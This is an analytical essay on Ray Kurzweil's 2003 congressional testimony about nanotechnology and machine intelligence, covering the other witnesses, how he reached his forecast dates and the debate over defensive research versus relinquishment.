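# Ray Kurzweil's 2003 testimony to Congress on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

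## The April 2003 hearing and its four witnesses

On 9 April 2003 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil testified before the Committee on Science of the US House of Representatives, which was considering a bill to fund research in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kurzweil told the committee that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. When a member asked how long it would take to produce an intelligence beyond any human's, he answered 26 years, which would be 2029. He also argued against broad relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a whole field of research as too dangerous, and in favour of spending more on defences.

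The hearing is still of interest mainly because of the dates Kurzweil gave. Forecasters seldom put such definite figures into the congressional record. As of December 2026, much of the period he described has passed, though the most important date is still a little over two years away.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Christine Peterson, one of the four witnesses, began her statement by distinguishing between two quite different activities that people called nanotechnology in 2003. The official transcript, the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), includes both her spoken account and a fuller written one.

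Near-term nanotechnology covers materials and devices with features under about 100 nanometres. Companies were already selling it, for instance as ceramic particles in sunscreen. Molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way to build large products with every atom in a designed place. Peterson explained that chemists could already arrange atoms exactly, but only in molecules. Manufacturers could make large, complicated objects but could not control the individual atoms in them. The goal was to do both. She described nanometre-scale factories in which conveyor belts and robotic arms would bring molecular parts together and bond them. She also showed the committee designs for a differential gear and the tip of a robotic arm, with every atom drawn in. She acknowledged that nobody could yet build either.

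The idea came from Eric Drexler, who published a technical paper on it in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. He proposed the assembler, a molecule-sized device that would guide chemical reactions precisely enough to build things to a plan. Any object large enough to pick up contains at least trillions of molecules, so a factory would need an enormous number of assemblers. The cheapest way to get them is probably self-replication, in which machines make copies of themselves. If every machine builds one copy in each round, a single machine becomes more than a trillion after 40 rounds. Living cells multiply this way, and Peterson and Kurzweil both pointed to biology as a reason to think that engineers could manage something similar.

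The same arithmetic makes self-replication dangerous. Kurzweil compared a failure of the mechanism that limits the copying to cancer. In the most feared outcome, known as gray goo, self-replicating nanobots (hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller) would multiply without limit and consume their surroundings. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the committee, raised gray goo in his opening remarks. He called it the most extravagant fear about the field and said he did not share it, but he worried that the debate could turn into gray goo.

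How we judge a forecast about nanotechnology depends heavily on what the speaker means by the word. Kurzweil predicted that small features would soon be everywhere, which was fairly safe because, as he noted, electronics already had features smaller than 100 nanometres in 2003. He also predicted working assemblers or nanobots, which was much bolder.

### Why the committee held it

In the hearing's charter, a briefing paper that opens the transcript, the committee traced the public debate to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote it because he feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would converge to produce intelligent, self-replicating machines that might make humans an endangered species. Joy's standing, which included having co-chaired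 the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, made him hard to ignore. Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was causing a stir while Joy repeated his warning at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. According to the charter, many experts had dismissed the scenario as science fiction, but the essay had prompted debate.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, brought the worry to a much larger audience. Its villains are swarms of nanoscale robots that replicate, learn and evolve quickly. Every witness had to deal with this image in some way, and the chemist Vicki Colvin opened her testimony with it.

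The committee's other reason was a failure to fund research on nanotechnology's societal implications. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field. The reviewers found that the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on societal implications for fiscal year 2001, received few and funded none. They blamed the design of the competition, in which social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers under a call written mainly for those fields, societal study was only one of six optional extras for an individual proposal, and the review panels included no social scientists. By the time of the hearing, the Foundation had begun to change its rules and required applicants for new fabrication centers to include a societal component.

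Boehlert and Mike Honda, a California Democrat, had introduced H.R. 766, the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, in February 2003. The bill provided for a national research programme with a coordination office and an outside advisory committee. InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* put its cost at $2.1 billion over three years. The bill also called for research on societal and ethical concerns and required agencies to integrate it with laboratory work as far as possible. Witnesses at a hearing on 19 March had supported that idea, and the April hearing was meant to work out the details. It was the first congressional hearing devoted to nanotechnology's effects on society, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003), and about 15 lawmakers came. Boehlert planned to have the committee amend and vote on the bill after the hearing, on 30 April.

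### What the witnesses wanted

Kurzweil, who spoke first, was one of the best-known inventors in the United States. In 1976 he had built the first machine to read printed text aloud to blind people. He later developed music synthesizers and speech recognition software, and he had founded nine companies. He received the National Medal of Technology in 1999 and entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2002. He had written two books on the future of machine intelligence, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He testified as a student of technological trends, not as a nanotechnologist, and said he had tracked those trends for two decades with a team of researchers. The committee had asked him, among other things, how anyone can anticipate the consequences of a technology.

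Colvin was the one witness who worked with nanomaterials in a laboratory. She directed the Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology at Rice University, and she was concerned about particles already on the market. Very small particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, which makes them promising in medicine but is also a reason to test them. She told the members that a silver bracelet does no harm, but people who swallow enough nanoscale silver turn blue. No one knew whether it was a problem that sunscreen put nanoscale ceramics on the skin. She based her case on this lack of knowledge, not on any demonstrated injury, and acknowledged that the particles could turn out to be benign.

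Colvin wanted toxicity studies done before industries grew up around the materials, and about five percent of the nanotechnology research budget spent on studying societal, ethical and environmental effects. Her model was the Human Genome Project, which had spent three to five percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). She thought this openness had helped the project avoid the public hostility that genetically modified food faced. She said her own field could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankrupt. Researchers would not correct the neglect on their own. When the Environmental Protection Agency asked for proposals on nanotechnology's applications, it got more than a hundred, but when it asked for studies of environmental impact, with much smaller awards, it got a handful.

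The extent of the neglect depends on what is counted. Colvin guessed that such studies received less than one percent of the nearly $1 billion in federal nanotechnology spending that year. After the hearing, Mike Roco, who directed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, gave Semiconductor Digest 2003 figures of $35 million for societal and educational implications and $55 million for research related to the environment, together around nine percent of the total. Most of the gap probably comes from how projects were labeled. Roco's first figure included education, and his second may well have included projects that use nanotechnology to clean up pollution as well as those that look for harm. Colvin had warned about this confusion and asked that the bill's advisory committee separate projects on environmental applications from those on environmental implications.

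Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, doubted that more expert study would be enough. He supported research on ethics but cautioned Congress against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He argued that scholars who depend on scientists for access tend to drift towards comfortable questions, and that professional bioethicists rarely say no. He proposed small panels of ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, chosen much as courts choose juries. They would read documents, question researchers, hear arguments from several sides and write reports with policy advice. He suggested they start by asking whether military uses of nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs. The National Science Foundation was already paying for experimental panels of this kind.

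Winner made the proposal because, he wrote, promoters of a new technology speak first and announce that the change is inevitable, and people who learn of it later find that they have no part in the negotiations. His main example was nuclear power, whose planners kept quiet about costs, safety and waste until public support collapsed. This put him at odds with Kurzweil, whose prepared statement called nanoscale technologies inevitable. Their positions are partly compatible, though, because even if nobody could stop the field, a panel could still advise on which parts of it deserved public money.

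Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, made the sharpest attack of the morning when he said the panels would inject bureaucracy into science and give a platform to "the very nuts" whom scientists were trying to overcome. Kurzweil defended Winner. He shared Rohrabacher's dislike of regulation, but thought that open debate, even when some of it was poorly grounded, was better than the breakdown over genetically modified crops in Europe.

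Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a Silicon Valley nonprofit founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology. She mainly asked for a feasibility review, in which proponents and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to a group of unbiased physicists. Without one, she argued, nobody would fund a serious project or be able to usefully study its consequences, and fears about the distant technology would spread to the harmless-looking products of near-term nanotechnology. She also favoured moving quickly, because a large project begun then would be visible and fairly easy to monitor, whereas better tools would later let many groups do the same work out of sight. Her prepared statement cites an unsourced estimate that a focused, well-funded project could reach its goal in 10 to 15 years.

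The disagreement over self-replicating machines showed why a review was worth asking for. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat who had done legal work on software, asked why anyone expected to build a small self-replicating machine when nobody had managed a large one. Peterson replied that an advantage of the nanoscale is that parts can be perfect in a way that large parts never are, because each atom is either in the right place or the wrong place. Kurzweil said that such machines were several generations of technology away, but that each generation was getting shorter. Colvin was not persuaded. She said that a working replicator needs a power source and has to perform several functions, and that at that size there are not enough pieces to fit together. She also warned that matter behaves differently at the nanoscale, so one cannot assume that devices will keep shrinking.

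These exchanges settled nothing, but they cast doubt on the claim in Kurzweil's prepared statement that the consensus now held nano-assembly to be feasible. Of the other three witnesses, the chemist thought many of the proposed schemes untenable, Winner said he knew too little to judge, and Peterson, the idea's strongest advocate at the hearing, described it as still controversial.

### The printed record

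Boehlert asked each witness to speak for about five to seven minutes, and Kurzweil's oral statement fills less than two pages of the transcript (pages 17 and 18). His prepared statement, on pages 19 to 47, begins with a longer version of the speech. It then sets out his models of technological progress, with charts, before turning to nanobots, economics and the dangers. The discussion with members runs from page 69 to page 93.

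Kurzweil made the claim about the 2020s in both his speech and his prepared statement, and in the statement he supported it with a measured rate of miniaturisation. He gave the figure of 26 years only in the discussion, when asked, and did not explain it, so the argument for 2029 has to come from his earlier writing.

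## What Kurzweil forecast and how he reached his dates

Kurzweil took up forecasting for commercial reasons. As an inventor in the 1970s, he came to think that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when they work. He began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving so he could design products around the parts that would exist when he finished. Over the next two decades he turned these models into a general theory, and nearly all the dates he gave the committee come from extending an exponential curve.

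### The law of accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's theory, people use one generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. This feedback makes a quantity such as computing speed per dollar grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor each year. Kurzweil added a second feedback, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises. He called the result double exponential growth.

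He thought competition kept this going. At his speech recognition company, the previous version of the software would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and the company could not give away the version before that.

Kurzweil described the life of any particular method as an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as engineers exhaust what the method can do. Pressure to find a replacement then builds, and a new method takes over and starts its own S-curve. Together, these successive curves form the long exponential.

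Computing is his best example. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 24 months. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that the improvement began long before the chip. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives examples of five methods of computing: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, a wartime code-breaking machine built from relays, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, the transistor computers of the first space launches, and personal computers with integrated circuits, the only method that Moore's law describes. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by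 2001.

Kurzweil wrote out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that computing power is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give dW/dt = cW, whose solution is the ordinary exponential W = W₀e^(ct). If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(kt), the equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(kt)W, whose solution is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself contains an exponential.

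The derivation is correct, but its result depends mostly on the assumption about how W grows. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, so that W grows in proportion to its own square root, the solution is a quadratic, which is far slower than any exponential. We therefore need data, not just the equations, to determine whether technology really grows exponentially. The data for computing are good. But Kurzweil claimed that the law held for all of technology, and airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s. Even in computing, five methods provide only four examples of one method successfully replacing another, and the theory doesn't determine when the next method will be ready.

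Kurzweil also applied the law to life on Earth. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes a single process in which evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more technology. In his testimony he listed milestones that came closer and closer together, from the first cells, which took billions of years, to the World Wide Web, which took a few years. This seems like weaker evidence than the computing data, because someone has to choose the milestones, and recent ones come to mind more easily.

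### Twenty-five years for a century of progress

Kurzweil believed experts usually go wrong by assuming the current pace of progress will continue. His favourite example was the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so a plan to finish in 15 years looked hopeless to them. The project ended slightly ahead of schedule.

He made the same argument about self-replicating nanotechnology. In the 2001 essay he recalled a Nobel laureate who had said on a panel that it would not arrive for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take that long at the current pace. But he believed that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the work would take only 25 years, which points to about 2026.

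Kurzweil's arithmetic slightly overstates the pace of progress. His figure of 25 years works if each decade counts at the speed reached by its end: ten years at double speed supply 20 years of progress, ten at four times the speed supply 40, and five at eight times the speed supply the last 40. If the pace rises smoothly, the same progress takes about 30 years. He appears to have used the same shortcut in claiming that the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress, since a smooth doubling gives just under 15,000. These differences matter less than the lack of any agreed unit of progress. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, the text of a talk from shortly before the hearing, Kurzweil granted that the pace of new methods was harder to measure than computing and that people could dispute his assumptions.

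### The shrinking of technology

Kurzweil based his forecast that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s on a single rate of shrinkage. He told the committee that electronic and mechanical technologies were both shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, which halves a length about every four years. At that rate, a feature 100 nanometres wide in 2003 would be about 18 nanometres wide in 2013 (100 ÷ 5.6) and 3.2 nanometres wide in 2023 (100 ÷ 5.6²). Another decade would bring it to 0.6 nanometres, the width of two or three silicon atoms, so the trend could not last much beyond the 2020s.

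The number looks a lot like Moore's law in another form. If transistors double every 24 months, a chip holds 32 times as many after a decade. On a flat chip of the same size, each transistor must then be narrower by a factor of 5.66, the square root of 32. This supports the figure for electronics but not for pumps, valves or motors, which would need their own measurements.

Shrinking the smallest parts to a few nanometres would also not necessarily make most technology nanotechnology. A telephone might qualify because of its chip, but a bridge would not. Kurzweil was more careful in the talk that Edge published, where he said that the cutting edge of mainstream technology would operate at the scale of several nanometres in the 2020s. Even a chip with three-nanometre features is not molecular nanotechnology. The shrinkage curve gives a date for small features, but it gives a date for assemblers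 or nanobots only if one assumes that they are mainly a matter of size.

### How much computing equals a brain

Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence start from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He put the number of connections between neurons at 100 trillion, each performing about 200 calculations a second, which gives 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain. The total for the roughly six billion people alive in 2003 is 1.2×10²⁶, which he rounded to 10²⁶ in the prepared statement. (The copy on his website, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), shows this as "1026" because the superscript was lost.) He treated the human total as essentially fixed, while the machine total kept doubling. In the Edge talk he said that machines were still millions of times behind and would match the human total in the 2020s. Twenty annual doublings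 make a factor of about a million, so this follows if the doublings continue.

In *The Singularity Is Near* he fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 this gives 10¹⁶, or roughly one brain. He also considered a stricter estimate, which requires a computer to simulate the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. That takes about 10¹⁹ calculations a second, around a thousand times as many, but on the same curve it delays the date only to about 2031. If the curve holds, then, even a large error about the brain changes the date relatively little. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time. If computers double in value every two years, a millionfold improvement takes 40 years, and with annual doubling it takes 20.

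Fast hardware is not enough for intelligence, and Kurzweil acknowledged that software was improving much more slowly. His solution was for researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region processes information, and use the same methods in machines. He expected them to be completing this work in the 2020s. One of the tools he had in mind was nanobots that would scan the brain from inside its blood vessels, so his forecast for machine intelligence depended partly on his forecast for nanobots.

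### The dated forecasts

The table gives the forecasts with the wording and page numbers in the House Science Committee transcript.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's wording | Date | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality for sight and hearing | "will be available by the end of this decade" | 2010 | 36 |
| End of Moore's law | "now expected before 2020" | 2019 | 25 |
| Three-dimensional molecular computing becomes the dominant hardware | "in the teen years of this century" | 2010s | 25 |
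| Most technology is nanotechnology | "by the 2020s" | 2020s | 19 |
| Brain-scale computers | "greater computational capacity than the human brain" | 2020s | 20 |
| A reverse-engineered brain | "completing the reverse engineering of the human brain" | 2020s | 20 |
| Cheap manufacturing | "virtually any product for pennies per pound" | 2020s | 20 |
| Lasting health | "in a healthy, optimal state indefinitely" | 2020s | 20 |
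| Virtual reality for all the senses | "By 2030, going to a web site will mean entering" it | 2030 | 35 |
| Nanobots in the bloodstream | "will be feasible within 30 years" | 2033 | 35 |
| Machine intelligence far ahead of biological | "well before the middle of this century" | before 2050 | 36 |

Some of these forecasts are much easier to check than others. The virtual reality of 2010 was a specific product. Glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, with the electronics in the glasses and woven into clothing, so that computers would disappear as separate objects. Forecasts that a device will be "feasible" are harder to check, because a device can be feasible without anyone having built it. Kurzweil assigned the five forecasts for the 2020s to the decade as a whole, not to particular years. He was not quite consistent about the decade, since elsewhere in the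 prepared statement he put ubiquitous nanotechnology two to three decades away, which runs to 2033. Two of the boldest claims, the brain-scale computers and the products at pennies per pound, are in the prepared text but not in his speech, so members who only listened to him missed them.

He expected molecular computing to be the sixth method in his series, taking over as flat chips reached their limit. Engineers would stack circuits in three dimensions, probably with carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He said a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. People thought this radical when he proposed it in 1999, but he told the committee that it had since become a mainstream view.

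Kurzweil's forecast of virtual reality for all the senses shows most clearly how he got from a laboratory result to a date. Nanobots would sit beside the nerve connections that carry signals from the eyes, ears and skin. To put someone in a virtual world, they would block the real signals and substitute artificial ones. When the person tried to move an arm, they would intercept that signal and move a virtual arm instead. Kurzweil pointed out that scientists at the Max Planck Institute had already built transistors that could detect a nearby neuron firing or make it fire, and had used them to control a living leech from a computer. In his view, the main remaining obstacles were size and cost, both of which he projected using trend curves.

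He reasoned in much the same way about medicine. One scientist had cured type 1 diabetes in rats by implanting a capsule whose seven-nanometre pores let insulin out and kept antibodies away from the cells inside. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, had designed robotic red blood cells that would let a person sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath. The capsule was a much simpler device than the robotic cells, which existed only as designs and which Kurzweil himself put two or three decades away.

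### Brad Sherman's question

The best-known date in the testimony came up separately, because Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, thought new kinds of intelligence were the most important thing nanotechnology might produce. He told the witnesses that intelligence was the most explosive thing in the universe, since it had given us nuclear fusion. He said less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to stop the weapons spreading. He compared the next step to Neanderthals meeting Cro-Magnons, and wondered whether the new intelligences would be our descendants, our competitors or a bit of both.

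Sherman recalled that Kurzweil had written that a non-biological intelligence would surpass human intelligence in roughly 30 years, by reverse-engineering the brain. Sherman was out of time, so he asked each witness to just shout out how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. He advised them to choose a number so large that no one could hold them to it, because the committee would forget their answers in less than a decade.

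Kurzweil said 26 years (2029) and Colvin said 45 (2048). Winner said he hoped it would never happen. He thought people would be profoundly distressed to learn that researchers were working towards a successor to the human species, and asked why public money should pay for it. Kurzweil objected that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, and that the technology would enhance our species without replacing it. Peterson said 25 to 30 years (2028 to 2033) and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress. She said a forecast for 30 years ahead might be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but is definitely wrong if it doesn't.

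These answers are less reliable than a survey of experts would be, because each witness had only a few seconds to reply and all but Kurzweil had already heard at least one number. Only Kurzweil based his figure on a model. Colvin said later in the hearing that, as a scientist, she felt uncomfortable making predictions so far out.

Sherman had also set a demanding standard, because a machine that surpasses any known human has to outperform the best people, whereas Kurzweil's brain estimate concerns a typical brain. Kurzweil defined strong AI in his prepared statement as artificial intelligence at human levels and beyond. He gave no single year for it, but came closest by placing brain-scale computers and the copied brain in the 2020s. The figure of 26 years fits that schedule. This is an inference, but if $1,000 bought one brain's worth of hardware in about 2023, researchers would have about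 six years left to get the software right.

### Objections in the room

Colvin's warning that matter behaves differently at the nanoscale was the most direct challenge to Kurzweil's method. Kurzweil had offered microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), machines with parts measured in thousandths of a millimetre, as a step towards nanobots. Colvin replied that if a MEMS device filled the hearing room, the structures she worked with would be the size of a baseball or smaller. She thought engineers would have to rethink how they build systems across such a difference in scale, and she called extrapolation a little dangerous.

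Her comparison implies a gap of about a hundredfold in length. If lengths shrink by a factor of 5.6 each decade, closing it takes about 27 years, close to the 30 that Kurzweil allowed for nanobots. The two therefore largely agreed on the size of the gap but disagreed about whether anyone could close it by making the same machines smaller, which can't be determined from a curve of past sizes. Chips had shrunk for decades without losing their function, which supports Kurzweil's view, but a transistor has no moving parts and does not need to copy itself.

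Wu exposed a similar weakness when he asked why a small self-replicating machine should be easier to build than a large one. Kurzweil first pointed to living cells, but Wu objected that engineers had not built them and that scientists could not yet explain how even some fairly simple proteins fold into their working shapes. Kurzweil conceded the point about proteins, though he expected a new generation of supercomputers to simulate the folding. He put self-replicating machines five to ten generations of technology away. He said a generation lasted two to four years at the time and would last one or two years a decade later. Using the midpoints of those generation lengths, the machines would arrive between about 2016 and 2023, several years earlier than his 25-year estimate from 2001.

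Peterson had a better reply on proteins. She said evolution selected them because they worked, not because they were predictable, so they tend to be barely stable. Engineers who design their own molecular machines can choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, so they don't need to solve the folding problem first. Her reply makes the task look less hopeless, but it doesn't provide a design for a machine that copies itself, which Wu was asking about.

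In his prepared statement, Kurzweil claimed a consensus that nano-assembly was feasible. But Colvin told the members that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines, and that the federal programme's list of technical goals did not include such machines. Peterson also called molecular manufacturing highly controversial, though she said she had followed the subject for more than 20 years without finding a substantive technical argument against it.

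## Defensive research or relinquishment, and what Congress did

Kurzweil agreed with most of what Bill Joy had written about the dangers. He told the committee that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often defended Joy against people who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy, which was to relinquish broad fields such as nanotechnology. In Kurzweil's view, the two men differed only about granularity, meaning how broad an area of research society should give up.

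### The case against a broad ban

Kurzweil's main argument was that nanotechnology consisted of hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller, so a government had no single project to stop. Most of these efforts had ordinary commercial aims, and each step was harmless in itself. Ending them all would mean ending nearly all technology, which he thought would take a totalitarian state. He drew support from the writing of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski had argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, because advanced medicine, for example, relies on chemistry, computing and a rich economy. Kurzweil agreed, but thought Kaczynski was badly wrong about whether the benefits were worth the risks.

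The argument is strong against a ban on everything with features below 100 nanometres, but weaker against a ban on molecular nanotechnology, which hardly anyone was pursuing in 2003. Peterson complained that nobody would fund a serious project. Congress could have refused money for assemblers without affecting chips or sunscreen. Kurzweil could reply that ordinary miniaturisation would lead to assemblers anyway, but this relies on the extrapolation that Colvin disputed.

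He also expected a ban to drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. He gave no historical example, but at least one partly fits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Wu offered the nuclear test ban as a counterexample. He described it as a ban on experiments, and said that many nations had accepted it and some people thought it had done good. A ban's success probably depends largely on how easily outsiders can detect the work. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nothing comparable can detect a small laboratory.

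Kurzweil thought Joy had made the danger look worse by imagining future weapons released into today's unprepared world. He argued that by the time anyone could make gray goo, others could make "blue goo", police nanobots that fight the destructive ones. Joy had warned that such an immune system might attack the world it was meant to defend, as in autoimmune disease. Kurzweil answered that people without an immune system would not last more than a few weeks. But he thought defences would keep up only if responsible researchers had the necessary knowledge, which a broad ban would take away from them. He called this a race and did not claim that the defenders were sure to win.

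He concluded from this that governments should spend far more on defences. He thought it was too early to design specific defences against nanobots, though he expected such defences to be necessary by the late 2010s. He wanted the money to go first to antiviral drugs, because he saw engineered diseases as the nearer threat.

Winner argued in his written statement that no technological change is foreordained, including this one (House Science Committee transcript, p. 57). He quoted the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." He thought a technology succeeds only when a broad coalition supports it, and that nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified food in Europe had lost that support.

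These cases show that public opposition can stop a technology in one place, but not that it can stop one everywhere, since other countries kept building reactors and growing the crops. Kurzweil's claim is more plausible if it means only that no single country could prevent nanotechnology.

### What Kurzweil would give up

Kurzweil called his alternative fine-grained relinquishment. Giving two examples from biology in his closing remarks (page 92), he said that society should not fund work on making common flu and cold viruses destructive, and that nobody should put the genomes of the ten top pathogens on the internet. He held to this position in October 2005, when he and Joy criticised the US government in the New York Times for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. So his support for open knowledge had limits, and he and Joy could agree on specific cases.

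For nanotechnology, he relied on guidelines from Peterson's Foresight Institute. Their central rule is that nobody should build an artificial replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One way to prevent this is to make replicators depend on materials that do not occur in nature. Under the guidelines, designers should also avoid replicators that can evolve, limit how far replicators can spread, and make them traceable. Products should not be able to copy themselves. Only responsible parties who have accepted the guidelines should receive the manufacturing technology, though anyone could have the products.

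The most technical safeguard was the broadcast architecture, an idea of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A living cell carries its own instructions in its DNA, but a replicator of this kind would carry none and would have to fetch them from a secure central server each time it made a copy. The copy would have to do the same. If something went wrong, the operators could end the copying by no longer sending the instructions.

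Kurzweil then explained how someone could defeat it. An attacker could modify the replicator to keep the instructions and pass them on. Designers could give it too little memory to hold them all, but the attacker could add memory. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had easily broken similar protections on music files. He thought the guidelines would probably prevent accidents, but that a determined enough opponent could get past each layer of protection. Peterson also considered deliberate abuse the hardest problem.

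Kurzweil wanted both guidelines and defences because guidelines restrain only the people who agree to follow them, and defences are needed against everyone else. His programme also included regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. He acknowledged, but only briefly, that balancing these against privacy would be one of the hard problems of the century.

### The computer-virus analogy

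Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which are also self-replicating but nonbiological, as evidence that defenders can keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers responded to each new threat without a central plan, and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of computers. He said the danger had stayed at "a nuisance level" in an unregulated industry that does not license programmers.

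He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people. He wrote that some viruses could, because software already monitored patients in intensive care and landed aircraft. He also argued that when viruses are not deadly, more people are willing to release them and society responds less forcefully, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a much more serious response. This is reasonable, but a stronger response helps only if there is time to make it.

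Winner made a different objection (pages 70–71). He argued that computer viruses exist within certain kinds of systems, whereas the new materials and processes of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the biosphere. He wanted researchers to test them on a limited scale first, because some harm would be irreversible. Kurzweil replied (pages 72–73) that nobody proposed releasing non-biological replicators into the natural environment, and that the guidelines were designed to prevent it. His reply covers accidents with replicators, but not ordinary nanoparticles, which people were already putting on their skin, or deliberate release, which he had admitted the guidelines were not enough to protect against.

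The most damaging test of the analogy came in June 2017, when Russian military hackers hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

The analogy held by Kurzweil's broad measure, since $10 billion was only about one part in 8,000 of world economic output that year. For Maersk and much of Ukraine, though, the attack was far more than a nuisance. It also complicates Kurzweil's argument about knowledge. NotPetya used a method that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret until someone leaked it. The secrecy had left the flaw unrepaired, which supports him, but the attackers got the method because it was published. Microsoft had released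 a fix three months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it, and NotPetya could also steal passwords to reach computers that had.

Criminals have since turned extortion by software into a business. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, exposed the data of about 190 million people. As of December 2026, no malicious program has brought down the internet, and nobody seriously proposes abandoning computers, so the strongest version of the early fear has not come true. But Maersk recovered within weeks because people can wipe a computer and restore it from a copy, which they cannot do with a body or an ecosystem. I think the analogy's most serious weakness is therefore the one Winner raised about reversibility.

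### Engineered disease and the regulators

Kurzweil saw regulation as one important difference between software and biology. Scientists working on a defence against bioterrorism need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he said, but a bioterrorist does not. He told the members that society could not take eight years to approve protection against an engineered pathogen, and that it would be unethical to test it on people. Wu pointed out that regulators had cleared some very effective cancer drugs within months.

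The FDA had already changed its rules in May 2002, before Kurzweil spoke. Its new animal rule lets it approve a drug on evidence of effectiveness from animals when human trials would be unethical, provided that the drug is safe in people. The FDA first used the rule in February 2003, for a drug to protect soldiers against a nerve agent, but it did not approve the first antiviral drug for smallpox until 2018.

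President Bush had also proposed Project BioShield in January 2003. The resulting 2004 law provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy defences and let the FDA authorise unapproved products in an emergency. The programme's first large contract, worth about $877 million, was for an anthrax vaccine, but the government cancelled it in 2006 after the manufacturer missed a deadline.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much better test. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine eleven months later, on 11 December, after a trial with about 44,000 participants. Regulation did not prevent a fast defence. The speed depended on emergency powers and years of earlier research, both of which Kurzweil would have favoured, and on the disease being widespread enough for a trial to show quickly that the vaccine worked. By the time the vaccine was authorised,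 countries had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. Kurzweil was too pessimistic about the regulators, but he had a good case for developing general defences in advance.

### Reception and the committee's vote

Trade publications covered the hearing mainly as a step in a spending bill's progress. InternetNews put the witnesses' concerns in its headline, and Semiconductor Digest asked the federal programme's director how much the programme was spending on those concerns. NetFuture, a newsletter on technology and responsibility, was more hostile. It published a shortened version of Winner's testimony (Talbott and Winner, 2003), and its editor, Stephen Talbott, complained that the committee's news release on the bill contained no word of caution. He also wondered whether one congressman had taken his promise of exciting new products from an old asbestos commercial.

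In *Contradictory intent*, Fisher and Mahajan (2006) quoted Kurzweil's claim that nanotechnology would help overcome pollution, poverty, disease and aging as an example of how people used the field to capture the imagination. They judged that most existing products fell far short of what futurists thought possible.

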